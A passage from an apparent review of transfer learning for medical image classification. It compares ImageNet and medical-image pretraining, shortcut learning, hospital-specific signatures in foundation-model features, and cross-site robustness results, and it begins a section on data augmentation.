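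The largest model needed only 30% to 62% of the medical training data to match the standard model. Large-scale pretraining gave the models a better starting level, but when the researchers reduced the medical training data, the performance of all the models fell at about the same relative rate. The full training sets were large, with almost 13,000 cases even for skin conditions.

In *From pre-training to downstream performance*, Krones (2026) compared models pretrained on ImageNet with models started from random weights, testing them at hospitals that supplied no training data. Mustafa and colleagues had left out this comparison. Krones fine-tuned every model on about 75,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and averaged the AUC over five conditions. After ImageNet and before fine-tuning, some models were also pretrained on 100,000 unlabelled medical images.

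| Starting point | NIH (same source) | Hanoi | Spain | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random | 0.778 | 0.779 | 0.848 | 0.689 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.807 | 0.852 | 0.872 | 0.712 |
| Transformer, random | 0.677 | 0.591 | 0.747 | 0.625 |
| Transformer, ImageNet | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.873 | 0.725 |
| Transformer, ImageNet then chest X-rays | 0.820 | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.749 |
| Transformer, ImageNet then retinal scans | 0.802 | 0.773 | 0.877 | 0.723 |
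| Transformer, ImageNet then chest CT | 0.797 | 0.770 | 0.872 | 0.719 |

Pretraining on ImageNet raised the AUC at all three outside sites for both types of network, so it also helped with patients unlike those in the training set. This is the most direct evidence here in favour of starting from photographs. The differences between columns mean less because the sites differ in disease mix and image quality. Chance also affected results more at the outside sites. When Krones repeated the fine-tuning of the ImageNet transformer with different random seeds, its AUC typically varied by about 0.002 on NIH images and 0.03 on those from Hanoi.

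Extra pretraining on chest X-rays from another hospital helped at every site. Extra pretraining on retinal scans or chest CT did not, and in Hanoi the average was lower than with ImageNet alone, though by no more than the variation between runs. Adding medical images therefore improved on photographs alone only when they were the same kind as those in the final task.

### Choosing between photographs and scans

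RadImageNet is the best-known attempt to replace ImageNet with medical images. It contains 1.35 million labelled images from CT, MRI and ultrasound, and its creators reported AUCs up to 9.4% higher than with ImageNet. Frees, Bolling and Bhagirath (2025) tried to confirm this advantage on knee MRI and breast ultrasound in *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification*. In their search across many model designs, RadImageNet did better for knees and ImageNet for breasts, with no statistically significant difference overall. Their test sets had only 103 and 78 images, too few to rule out a difference of several points.

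RadImageNet's advantage looks clearer when the backbone is frozen. *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss* (2026) compared ResNet-50 backbones pretrained on the two collections and found RadImageNet better on all four tasks: two kinds of knee injury, breast lesions and thyroid nodules. Fine-tuning can make up for some of the mismatch between pretrained features and new images, but a frozen backbone cannot adapt, so it matters more that its features suit the images from the start.

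Other comparisons favour photographs. In *Cats, not CAT scans*, van den Brandt, Fok and colleagues (2021) compared nine datasets for pretraining a network, which they tested on skin images, chest X-rays and tissue slides. ImageNet gave the best result for all three. But a set of only 5,640 photographs of textures, such as stripes and honeycombs, came second for two of them, so size was not the only factor. The researchers also reviewed 12 earlier papers. Three favoured medical images, three favoured photographs, two found no difference and the rest reached no definite conclusion.

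A recent study of dental X-rays shows that "medical" is too broad a category for choosing pretraining images. In *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification*, Rahman and Bagci (2026) sorted 5,300 X-rays from two clinics in Bangladesh into four classes: healthy, decayed, crowned and root-treated. They measured performance with macro-F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct and gives each class equal weight. The same network scored 0.979 when pretrained on ImageNet and 0.937 when pretrained on chest X-rays, which look little like X-rays of a single tooth.

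The ImageNet model also did well when Rahman and Bagci trained it on data from one clinic and tested it on data from the other. Macro-F1 fell by an average of only 0.008. The clinics used identical equipment, so the test covered new patients and staff but not a new machine. Sensitivity for decay, the hardest class, averaged 0.95 in one direction and 0.88 in the other, where it varied widely between training runs. The researchers did not repeat the test with the chest X-ray model, so the two starting points were compared only on patients from the combined dataset.

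A model that generates medical scans can do better when pretrained on photographs alone than when also pretrained on other scans. In *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (2026), a model pretrained on ImageNet and then trained directly on multi-channel brain MRI had an error score of 40, where lower means closer to real scans. Adding a stage of pretraining on single-channel brain scans raised the error to 51, and adding one on a broader radiology collection raised it to 75.

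To test whether the best source dataset can be predicted in advance, Juodelyte, Ferrante and colleagues (2024), in *On dataset transferability in medical image classification*, trained more than 20,000 models across 15 source datasets and 11 medical tasks. Public medical datasets, alone or combined, could outperform ImageNet. Existing methods for predicting the best source did no better than simple baselines, although the researchers' own method improved on them. Van den Brandt and colleagues found that neither human ratings of how similar two datasets looked nor a computed measure predicted the results well. For now a team has to try several sources and pick the one that scores best, which is unreliable on a small dataset because the scores are noisy.

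It is also difficult to decide which form of pretraining is better. *Mitigating Overfitting in Medical Imaging* (Matas, Nogales and colleagues, 2025) compared pretraining on ImageNet with pretraining on unlabelled skin images. The ImageNet model classified 75% of the held-back images correctly, and the skin model 65%. The ImageNet model had reached 87% on its training images, while the skin model did about equally well on both sets. This smaller gap does not show that the skin model generalised better, as the researchers concluded, because the ImageNet model still got more new images right. The ImageNet model's higher score might come from a shortcut, as they suspected, but they could not check this without images from another source.

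### Planted shortcuts

Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Matters*, tested directly for shortcuts. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet or RadImageNet and fine-tuned them on small datasets in which they controlled the shortcut. For lung masses they used 248 chest X-rays and 500 CT images, about as many as an ordinary hospital project would have. For a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) they used 400 X-rays.

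They tested four shortcuts:

- a small tag in the upper left of the image
- denoising, a slight smoothing of the kind that scanner software applies
- noise, a faint grain like that of a low-dose scan
- the patient's sex, with more women among the patients who had the condition

The smoothing and the grain were too faint for a person to see. The researchers varied how many of the positive training images contained the shortcut, from none to all. They then tested each model on two sets of images. The ordinary set had the same pattern as the training data. In the reversed set, every negative image contained the shortcut, so a model that relied on it would make errors.

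On the ordinary test, the ImageNet and RadImageNet models scored about the same, and their AUCs rose as the shortcut became more reliable. On the reversed test, the ImageNet model did worse. On CT images with the tag, its AUC fell from 0.84 when none of the positive training images had the tag to 0.02 when all of them did. An AUC of 0.02 means that the model ranked the healthy image above the diseased one in 98% of pairs. The RadImageNet model's AUC fell to 0.22, still far worse than guessing.

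With denoising, the ImageNet model fell from 0.70 to 0.01, and the RadImageNet model fell only from 0.83 to 0.60. When the shortcut was patient sex, the difference between the two models was smaller, averaging 0.12 in AUC, but still statistically significant. Patient sex was the most realistic of the four shortcuts, because real bodies vary in many ways and the researchers had not drawn anything onto the images.

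Noise in X-rays was an exception. Both models relied on it heavily, whereas in CT scans the RadImageNet model relied on it less. RadImageNet contains no X-rays, and noise appears as separate grains in an X-ray but as streaks in a CT scan. The researchers suggest that pretraining had therefore not prepared the network for X-ray grain. Both models relied on the shortcut less when the researchers made it harder to detect by using two levels of noise instead of noise in some images and none in others.

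Training networks from scratch was no safer than pretraining them on ImageNet. On CT, the networks trained from scratch did about as badly on the reversed test. On the lung-mass X-rays, they seemed to resist the shortcuts, but mainly because they classified nearly every image as negative. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that pretraining on photographs creates the weakness. It suggests that small datasets produce the weakness anyway, and that pretraining on suitable medical images reduces it. The results held for four convolutional networks, and the researchers did not test transformers.

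### Why the source makes a difference

The same group looked for an explanation in image frequencies. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, such as the dark area of a lung, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as grain and sharp edges. In *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging*, Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues (2024) measured which frequencies most influenced each network's predictions. ImageNet networks were most sensitive to middle and high frequencies, and RadImageNet networks to low ones. These sensitivities largely remained after fine-tuning. Noise and denoising mostly change the middle and high frequencies of an image, to which the ImageNet networks are most sensitive.

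To test whether this was the cause, the researchers edited the pretraining images. They removed the fine detail from ImageNet, which required merging its 1,000 categories into three, and boosted the fine detail in RadImageNet. They fine-tuned the new networks on 375 CT images with planted noise and 375 knee MRI images with planted denoising. The earlier results reversed, with the network pretrained on sharpened medical images relying on the shortcut and the one pretrained on blurred photographs resisting it as well as the original RadImageNet network had, or better.

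The protection therefore came from the frequencies the network had learned to use, not from the medical content of the images. If so, it should fail against a low-frequency shortcut, such as one hospital's X-rays being brighter overall. *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss* provides a hint of this, as RadImageNet features ranked last or nearly last for robustness to changes in brightness and contrast. But the comparison was uneven because some of the competing models adjusted each image's brightness before analysing it.

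Blurring every image can also remove fine patterns that help with diagnosis. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained models using only patterns that people cannot interpret and that tiny changes to an image can disrupt. Across five medical tasks, these models did far better than chance. Models trained to avoid such patterns were less accurate on ordinary test images but more accurate when the researchers altered the images in controlled ways. A hospital that will use a model only on its own scanner may therefore have more reason to let it use these patterns than a company that sells one to hundreds of hospitals.

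### From planted shortcuts to real hospitals

Planting a shortcut lets researchers know exactly what they changed. If two models differ only in their pretraining and only one fails when the researchers move the planted tag to the healthy patients, the pretraining must be responsible. The experiment also shows that an ordinary test set can fail to reveal any difference between the models.

The AUC fell as far as 0.02 only because the tag was on every diseased training image and then on every healthy test image. A new hospital is more likely to use a different tag, or none, so the model would lose the false clue but not be misled by it. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used milder tests, with the planted shortcut either spread evenly across healthy and diseased patients or removed. All its models did much better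 on the images without the shortcut than on those where it was evenly spread. Shortcuts in real data are also usually weaker and more varied, and several may occur together. Experiments with a planted tag cannot show which shortcuts a particular dataset contains, or how well a model will work on patients whose disease looks different.

Haynes and colleagues at Robert Gordon University in Scotland used a COVID-19 X-ray dataset with shortcuts, meaning differences between images that a model could use to identify COVID-19 cases without detecting the disease. The COVID-19 X-rays came from medical websites and publications, while all the others came from one hospital in California. The two groups differed in resolution and many other ways unrelated to the disease. The training set had only about 80 COVID-19 images and 2,000 others.

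The researchers fine-tuned DenseNet-121 from three starting points. The first was the network pretrained on ImageNet. The second was that network after further training to recognise pneumonia on about 4,400 chest X-rays. The third came from other researchers, who had pretrained it on chest X-rays and then on a private collection with more than 3,000 COVID-19 images. The table gives the AUC on images from the same source and on three outside datasets. For the last column, the researchers covered the lungs with black boxes, so a model relying on signs of disease should score close to 0.5.

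| Starting point | Same source | Web and Brazilian images | Hospitals in several countries | Granada, Spain | Same source, lungs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.946 | 0.718 | 0.569 | 0.571 | 0.877 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.629 | 0.672 | 0.764 | 0.743 | 0.453 |
| Chest X-rays and private COVID-19 images | 0.881 | 0.782 | 0.825 | 0.772 | 0.614 |

The ImageNet model identified the COVID-19 images almost as well with the lungs hidden, so it must have been relying mainly on something other than the lungs. It did little better than guessing at the outside hospitals. Performance dropped much more with the lungs covered for the two models with chest X-ray pretraining, and these models were more accurate on images from Granada and the multi-country dataset. The web and Brazilian images are weaker evidence because some came from the same websites as the training images.

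A team that had only the internal test would have chosen the ImageNet model and rejected the chest X-ray model, whose internal AUC of 0.629 was the lowest of the six models in the study. That low score also makes the chest X-ray model's steady performance less impressive, since a model can be steady by being mediocre on every test. Its AUCs of 0.764 and 0.743 on the external tests are better evidence because they are well above the ImageNet model's, although they are still modest for a diagnostic test.

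The best model's results reflect both chest X-ray pretraining and thousands of additional COVID-19 images. The additional images alone were not enough, since the network scored only 0.618 on the multi-country images and 0.637 in Granada before fine-tuning on the small public dataset. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 0.825 and 0.772, so the network learned something useful about the disease even from a dataset full of shortcuts. A simple four-layer network trained from scratch on the same data also fell from 0.840 on the internal test to 0.505 in Granada, and still scored 0.761 with the lungs covered, so pretraining on photographs was not the only cause of the failures.

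## Experiments on foundation models pretrained on medical images

In Haynes and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, the models pretrained on chest X-rays did better at outside hospitals than the one pretrained only on photographs. Developers of medical foundation models apply the same idea on a much larger scale, pretraining on tens of thousands to millions of mostly unlabelled medical images.

The argument for pretraining on medical images is that scans are plentiful but labels are scarce. A network trained on scans of lungs, livers and tumours from many scanners should produce features that separate healthy from diseased tissue. A hospital's few hundred labelled patients then only have to show which features go with which diagnosis, so it should matter less that they are few and all from one place. Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *nnFoundation*, make this argument for three-dimensional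 scans. They pretrained two networks on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 sources and then fine-tuned them to outline organs and tumours. They evaluated the outlines with the Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline and is 100 for a perfect match. With only 10 labelled cases, pretraining raised the score by an average of 3 points over training from scratch.

Pretraining on scans helps when labels are few, at least for segmentation. It may still not help when a model is used at a new hospital. Researchers have tested the effect of changing hospitals mostly on tissue slides, mammograms and brain scans.

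### How the models learn without labels

In self-supervised learning, developers give the network a task whose answers are already in the images. In masked autoencoding, which Harsy and colleagues used, the software hides part of each scan and the network learns to fill it in. DINO-family methods, common in pathology, train the network to produce matching features for differently cropped and recoloured versions of one image. Contrastive methods also penalise the network when different images get similar features.

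Image-text pretraining trains a network to match each scan with the report a radiologist has already written for it, rather than with another patient's report. Reports describe findings and rarely mention the scanner, so the network should learn features related to disease rather than to the scanner.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that self-supervised tasks reward the network for capturing any structure that recurs in the data, including the effects of a laboratory's dyes and scanner. For example, a network filling in a missing piece of a tissue slide has to reproduce the laboratory's shade of pink as well as the shapes of the cells.

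To test the features, researchers usually freeze the backbone and fit a linear classifier, such as logistic regression, to its output. Some use a nearest-neighbour classifier instead, which gives each image the most common label among the images with the most similar features. Both classifiers are so simple that differences in accuracy come mainly from the backbone. Researchers can measure a site signature with the same test by using the hospital as the label instead of the disease.

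### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Before a pathologist examines a tissue sample, a laboratory slices it, stains it and often scans it. The colours vary with the dyes, the procedure and the scanner, so slides carry a strong signature of the centre that made them. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) measured how much these signatures affect the features of ten publicly available models. They used 2,000 small image patches from five centres and five types of cancer, each from a different organ.

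For each patch they found the 50 patches with the most similar features, its neighbours. Their Robustness Index, added up over all patches, is

*R* = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital).

Suppose a breast cancer patch from hospital A has ten neighbours. Five are breast cancer from hospital A, one is breast cancer from another hospital, three are other cancers from hospital A, and one is a different cancer from a different hospital. Six neighbours share the patch's cancer type and eight share its hospital, so the index is 6/8, or 0.75. A value below 1 means similarity depends more on the hospital than on the disease.

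Virchow2, with an index of 1.2, was the only one of the ten models to exceed 1. It improved on its predecessor Virchow, which scored 0.93, but Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than Phikon's 0.84. Logistic regression on Phikon-v2's features identified the hospital correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

The index needs to be read alongside accuracy. Features with no information would also score about 1 on this dataset, because two patches picked at random have a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and a 21% chance of sharing a hospital.

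When a nearest-neighbour classifier chose the wrong cancer type, De Jong and colleagues checked which hospitals the misleading neighbours came from. With five hospitals, a fifth of these neighbours would come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This links the hospital signature to actual mistakes, but a nearest-neighbour classifier is an unfavourable case because it weights every feature equally, whereas a fitted classifier can learn to give little weight to features that don't help.

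### PathoROB and the patches that one average hides

PathoROB, a larger benchmark by Kömen and colleagues, covers 20 models, 34 centres and 28 classes of tissue. Its revised index excludes neighbours that match on both hospital and tissue, or on neither, because they don't show which of the two matters more. The index is the share of the remaining neighbours that match on tissue. It runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 hospital and tissue have equal influence. In the example above, one neighbour matches only on cancer type and three match only on hospital, so the revised index is 0.25.

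In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025), the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and those pretrained on more data tended to score higher. Standardising slide colours and correcting the features for each hospital did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres, even when combined.

Grisi and colleagues found that the revised index can rest on a small part of the data. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node images from Dutch hospitals, only 10% to 46% of patches had any neighbour that counted, depending on the model. They therefore proposed a measure that gives every patch a score:

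margin = (*d*ₕ − *d*ₜ) / (*d*ₕ + *d*ₜ).

Here *d*ₜ is the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same tissue class from other hospitals, and *d*ₕ is the average distance to the five nearest patches with a different tissue class from the same hospital. A positive margin means that tissue class affects the distances more than hospital does. Virchow2's median margin was 0.20, which means that *d*ₕ was 1.5 times *d*ₜ for a typical patch.

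Seven of the 20 models had a negative median margin on Camelyon. Even with Virchow2, the hospital mattered at least as much as the tissue for 13% of patches, and with Hibou-L this was true for 99%. Yet Hibou-L's features distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 97% accuracy, about the same as those of CONCH, which had one of the two highest median margins. A team that tests only on hospitals already in its dataset would see almost no difference between Hibou-L and CONCH.

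Grisi and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. It recognised tumours with 92% accuracy, slightly below all 20 pathology models, but its median margin was higher than those of 11 of them. Pretraining on tissue images improved the recognition of disease in every case and often strengthened the hospital's influence.

To test whether a low margin leads to worse predictions, the researchers trained linear classifiers on data in which they gradually increased the correlation between tissue class and hospital. The design is the same as in the planted-shortcut experiment of the previous section, with real site signatures instead of tags. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy. Across the three datasets, the rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93 for hospitals in the training data and between 0.64 and 0.85 for other hospitals. The margin is therefore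 a good guide to how easily a model comes to rely on this shortcut, but a weaker guide to performance at a new hospital, where other differences also matter.

### Fine-tuning the signature away

Two groups have tried to remove the signature from existing pathology models. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues fine-tuned ten models in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). All ten improved, and their average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The group released two of the models but did not explain its method. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) presents an open alternative called SPECTRA.

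SPECTRA uses a public dataset, PLISM, made from slices of the same block of tissue. Its creators stained the slices in 13 ways and scanned each on seven scanners, giving 91 versions of the same 16,278 locations. At each training step, the software picks two versions and 900 locations. Given a patch from one version, the network has to find the patch from the same location among the 900 in the other version. Those 900 patches all have the same stain and scanner, so the network cannot find the match by colour alone and has to rely on the tissue. The procedure trains under 5% as many parameters as the original network has, and the researchers kept only networks saved 100 to 200 steps into training.

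The table shows the PathoROB index for the five models that both groups fine-tuned.

| Model | Original | After fine-tuning by Filiot and colleagues | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The weakest model gained most, and the other four ended up almost level. Filiot and colleagues also checked how Phikon-v2's features grouped the Camelyon patches, which came from five hospitals not included in the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the groups partly matched the hospitals and were unrelated to whether a patch contained tumour. Afterwards, they matched the presence of tumour and were almost unrelated to the hospital. Fine-tuning therefore also reduced the influence of hospital signatures that were absent from the fine-tuning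 data.

The gains on medical tasks were much smaller. The 43% improvement in overall performance that Filiot and colleagues report comes from rankings against other models. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations and survival, rose from 54.9 to 56.6. With SPECTRA, the average AUC on 38 similar tasks rose for all seven models, by 0.009 to 0.038.

SPECTRA also worsened calibration for four of the seven models. On one task built from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. This drop may be a good sign, because hospital and cancer type are linked in this collection and the original models could have used the hospital as a clue. It may equally mean that the fine-tuning removed useful information about the tissue, and the experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

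The SPECTRA researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so their index scores are somewhat inflated. More importantly, neither group measured whether a diagnostic classifier trained at one hospital became more accurate at another. The fine-tuned features depend less on the laboratory, and the shortcut experiment by Grisi and colleagues makes it plausible that they lead to more reliable diagnoses, but this is still untested.

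### Mammograms from twelve countries

For mammography there is a direct test on outside data. Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, compared 15 frozen backbones on 15 public datasets from 12 countries. For each of three tasks, they trained a linear classifier on one dataset and tested it on all the others with suitable labels:

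- BI-RADS, the radiologist's five-step rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks, with training data from Vietnam
- breast density, in four classes, with training data from the United States
- cancer status, with training data from Australia

For both BI-RADS and density, the AUC was on average 0.092 lower outside the source dataset than inside it. This is a substantial loss, given that the backbones were supposed to compensate for the narrow labelled data. Some of it may come from the labels, since radiologists in different countries may rate the same breast differently, and no backbone can correct for that.

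For cancer status, the average AUC was 0.017 higher on the outside datasets than on the source dataset, but this is weak evidence of robustness. The source score was based on only 44 examinations with cancer, and the outside datasets used different definitions of cancer. The Vietnamese labels, for instance, came from BI-RADS ratings. The tasks also differed in difficulty, because some datasets came from screening and others contained an unusually high share of cancers.

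The next table gives the average AUC on outside datasets for six of the backbones.

| Backbone | Pretraining | BI-RADS | Density | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Photographs | 0.635 | 0.848 | 0.677 |
| DINOv3-EMBED | Photographs, then one mammography dataset | 0.601 | 0.853 | 0.626 |
| RAD-DINO | General radiology images | 0.588 | 0.845 | 0.565 |
| VersaMammo | Three mammography datasets | 0.559 | 0.853 | 0.581 |
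| MaMA | Mammograms with text | 0.646 | 0.865 | 0.718 |
| Mammo-FM | Mammograms with reports | 0.688 | 0.846 | 0.714 |

DINOv3, which was pretrained only on photographs, predicted BI-RADS category and cancer better than every image-only model pretrained on medical images. When Nguyen and colleagues trained it further on unlabelled mammograms from EMBED, a large American dataset, its AUC for cancer fell from 0.677 to 0.626. Its density predictions improved slightly, but they also trained the density classifier on EMBED.

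The two best models for cancer had learned from mammograms together with text, which supports the idea that text directs a network's learning towards signs of disease. MaMA is weaker evidence for this, because its developers generated the text from recorded data that included density and BI-RADS, so its pretraining was partly ordinary training on labels. Mammo-FM used real clinical reports, and it did better than MaMA on BI-RADS but worse on density, which such reports don't state explicitly. Text therefore seems to help a model learn the features that the text describes.

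An AUC of about 0.72 for cancer is still low for clinical use, though the system was minimal, a frozen backbone with a linear classifier, and fine-tuning might well improve it. Despite these losses, the source dataset was a useful guide for choosing a backbone, because backbones that ranked high on it also tended to rank high elsewhere. The rank correlation was 0.89 for BI-RADS, 0.76 for density and 0.61 for cancer, which had noisy labels.

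Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues (2025) found a steeper fall in an earlier comparison, *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography*. They trained a separate linear classifier on each of several datasets to sort mammograms by diagnosis, and measured performance with the F1 score, as in the dental X-ray study. With features from Mammo-CLIP, a model pretrained on mammograms and reports, F1 averaged 0.73 on test images from the same dataset and 0.32 on images from others. With features from DINOv2, which was pretrained on photographs, the average fell from 0.62 to 0.32, so Mammo-CLIP had an advantage only on images from the same dataset.

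Mammo-CLIP's advantage over DINOv2 returned when Germani and colleagues trained one classifier on all the datasets together, with F1 scores of 0.65 for Mammo-CLIP and 0.57 for DINOv2. Mammo-CLIP's features contained more information about disease, but a classifier trained on one dataset had not learned to use it in a way that worked on the others. F1 also depends on how common each diagnosis is, which differed greatly between the datasets, so the drop in F1 on other datasets is probably larger than the real drop in performance.

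### Whether a detectable site means an unreliable diagnosis

Many of these studies treat it as a warning sign if a model's features reveal which hospital a scan came from. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) tested whether pretraining is responsible, using brain MRI from 546 people at six sites. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, features from a network pretrained on about 41,000 British brain scans identified the site with a score of 0.95. Features from the same network with random parameters and no training scored 0.96. Rahbar then shrank each scan to a blurred cube of 12 × 12 × 12 points and fitted a classifier directly to those cubes, without a network, which scored 0.95.

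The signature was therefore in the scans before pretraining, and almost any method of processing them will preserve it. Age, sex and autism diagnosis explained very little of it. A high score for identifying the hospital doesn't show that pretraining has gone wrong, or that a classifier built on the features will use the signature.

Rahbar also tested whether pretraining improved predictions of age, sex or diagnosis, and found no reliable benefit. All the predictions were poor, so the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit. It did show how misleading a small test can be. On one random split of the patients, pretraining seemed to give a clear advantage in five of 30 comparisons, but only one of them remained when the results were averaged over 50 splits.

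In other experiments too, the best-performing models had a clear signature. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven pathology models on grading prostate cancer, training on eight slides and testing on a ninth. HistoEncoder, which was pretrained on prostate tissue, had the strongest signature, with features that identified the slide 90% of the time. It was also the most accurate on unseen slides, at 60%, while Virchow2 reached only 47%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a stronger signature meant less accurate diagnosis, although with nine slides in total, all from one centre, the ranking could be due to chance. In the mammography benchmark, the features of the best models, MaMA and Mammo-FM, also visibly grouped images by dataset.

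If the signature does not cause classifiers to fail on new datasets, something else must. In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) used 17 public brain MRI datasets to look for the cause. Few disease labels appear in more than one of these datasets, so they used the type of MRI scan as the label. The four common types differ in, for example, whether fluid looks dark or bright. Within a single dataset, classifiers identified the type with 84% to 97% accuracy from each of the eight sets of features compared. The researchers then trained a classifier on all the datasets but one and tested it on the remaining one. For six of the eight feature sets, accuracy fell to between 44% and 55%, compared with 25% for guessing.

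Luu and Tuchinov's explanation is that the features distinguish scan types differently in different datasets. Suppose there are two features, and one type of scan has a higher value than another on the first feature at hospital A, but on the second at hospital B. Each hospital's scans are easy to tell apart, but a classifier trained at A uses only the first feature and fails at B. If B's values were all higher by the same amount, subtracting each hospital's average would solve the problem, but this did not help when Luu and Tuchinov tried it. Whether the difference between scan types pointed in the same direction in the new dataset as in the others did predict success.

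How well a model identified the source dataset, however, did not predict its accuracy on new datasets. 3DINO, pretrained on about 100,000 scans of many organs, was the best at identifying the source dataset and also did best on new datasets, with an accuracy of 72%. SAM-Med3D, also pretrained on many organs, reached 69%. BrainIAC and BrainFM, pretrained only on brain scans, did not do significantly better than an untrained network. This comparison, with two models of each kind, suggests that variety in the pretraining images matters more than a match with the target organ. DINOv3's results on mammograms suggest the same.

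Image preparation mattered nearly as much. Another network, MedicalNet, improved from 44% to 60% when the researchers changed only how they scaled each scan's brightness, which a hospital can try at almost no cost.

When the researchers repeated the test with the patient's sex as the label, accuracy on new datasets was between 51% and 69%, where guessing would give 50%, and 3DINO had no clear advantage. Signs of disease are often subtler than scan type, so the result for sex may better indicate how well the models would perform at diagnosis. Luu and Tuchinov also cite Mouheb and colleagues, who compared BrainIAC and 3DINO on African and non-African patients and linked the gaps in performance to the size of the datasets. If that is right, the shortage of African scans explains at least some of the difference between the groups.

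These findings also explain why it is hard to remove a signature afterwards. Luu and Tuchinov tried four standard methods on all eight sets of features, and none of the 32 combinations significantly improved accuracy on new datasets. The features that identify the dataset also carry part of the difference between scan types, so removing one damages the other. Rahbar found the same problem in a model that outlines brain structures. The model was trained on two sites and reached a Dice score of 84 at other sites with the signature intact. When he removed the signature throughout the network, the score fell to 18, whereas removing an equal amount of random information left it at 83. SPECTRA avoids this problem by using images of the same tissue under different conditions, from which the network can learn what should stay the same. Ordinary collections from different hospitals contain different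 patients, so they lack these matched images.

A site signature is therefore dangerous mainly when the training data link it to the diagnosis, as in the experiments by Grisi and colleagues. The team with 300 X-rays from a single hospital cannot have this problem in the same way, because all its images carry the same hospital's signature, though differences between scanners or wards within the hospital can cause a similar problem. Its greater risk, which Luu and Tuchinov describe, is that the features that separate sick from healthy patients there will not do so elsewhere.

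### Fine-tuning after pretraining on two million scans

Nearly all these tests used frozen backbones. Harsy and colleagues, who fine-tuned theirs, provide the strongest evidence for large-scale pretraining. In seven outlining experiments, they fine-tuned each model on one dataset and tested it on another with different sites, scanners and patients. They had removed any scans in their test sets from the pretraining data.

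The pretrained convolutional network scored 84.4 Dice points on data from the same source and 74.9 on the outside data, keeping 88.8% of its performance. Models trained from scratch scored 70.4 on the outside data and kept 87.4%, which implies a score of about 80.6 at the source. Pretraining narrowed the loss only slightly, from about 10 points to 9.5, because most of its advantage on outside data was also present on data from the source. For a hospital, pretraining still adds 4.5 points on unfamiliar scans.

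Pretraining on many medical images did not always produce such a gain. Merlin, an earlier foundation model, scored 70.5 on the outside data, no better than training from scratch, and another, CURIA, scored 62.7. Across 34 outlining tasks in which the training and test data came from the same source, none of the earlier foundation models beat nnU-Net, a well-established program that trains a new network for each dataset. Harsy and colleagues cannot say whether their own model succeeded because of the number of scans, their variety or the way they selected them, since testing that would have meant repeating the pretraining many times.

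The results for outlining may not carry over to diagnosis. On eight classification datasets, pretraining raised the transformer's average AUC by 8.3 points over training from scratch, but it made the convolutional network worse. The test data came from the same source as the training data, so these results don't show how well a diagnostic model would work elsewhere.

Harsy and colleagues also sent the pretrained models to outside institutions, which fine-tuned and tested them on their own data. Pretraining helped there too, especially when there were few labels. Because the institutions adapted the models to their own patients first, this was a much easier test than using another hospital's finished model unchanged.

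## Experiments on data augmentation and synthetic images

Data augmentation modifies scans from the hospital's own patients and adds only the developers' assumptions about how images can vary. A pretrained backbone adds information from other people's scans. Synthetic images can do either, depending on whose scans the generator was trained on.

### Augmentation as an assumption

Each augmentation changes an image in a particular way, and developers assume that the label stays the same. For example, they assume that a scan rotated by five degrees has the same label as the original. The software usually applies a new random change each time it uses a scan in training, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same image twice.

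Geometric changes rotate, shift, scale, mirror or bend the image. Intensity changes alter brightness, contrast, sharpness or noise to imitate other scanners and settings. Stain-colour changes apply only to tissue slides. Most laboratories colour these slides with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue, and eosin, which turns the surrounding material pink. The software estimates how much of each dye is present at every pixel, varies the two amounts separately and recombines them into a new image.

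Mixing methods combine two patients. MixUp averages their images and labels:

new image = *λx*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*x*₂, new label = *λy*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*y*₂.

With *λ* = 0.7, mixup blends an X-ray of a collapsed lung with one of a healthy lung and labels the result 0.7 for collapsed lung. CutMix instead pastes a rectangle from one image into the other. Neither result looks like a real patient's X-ray, so the assumption that the label is correct is harder to defend than it is for a small rotation.

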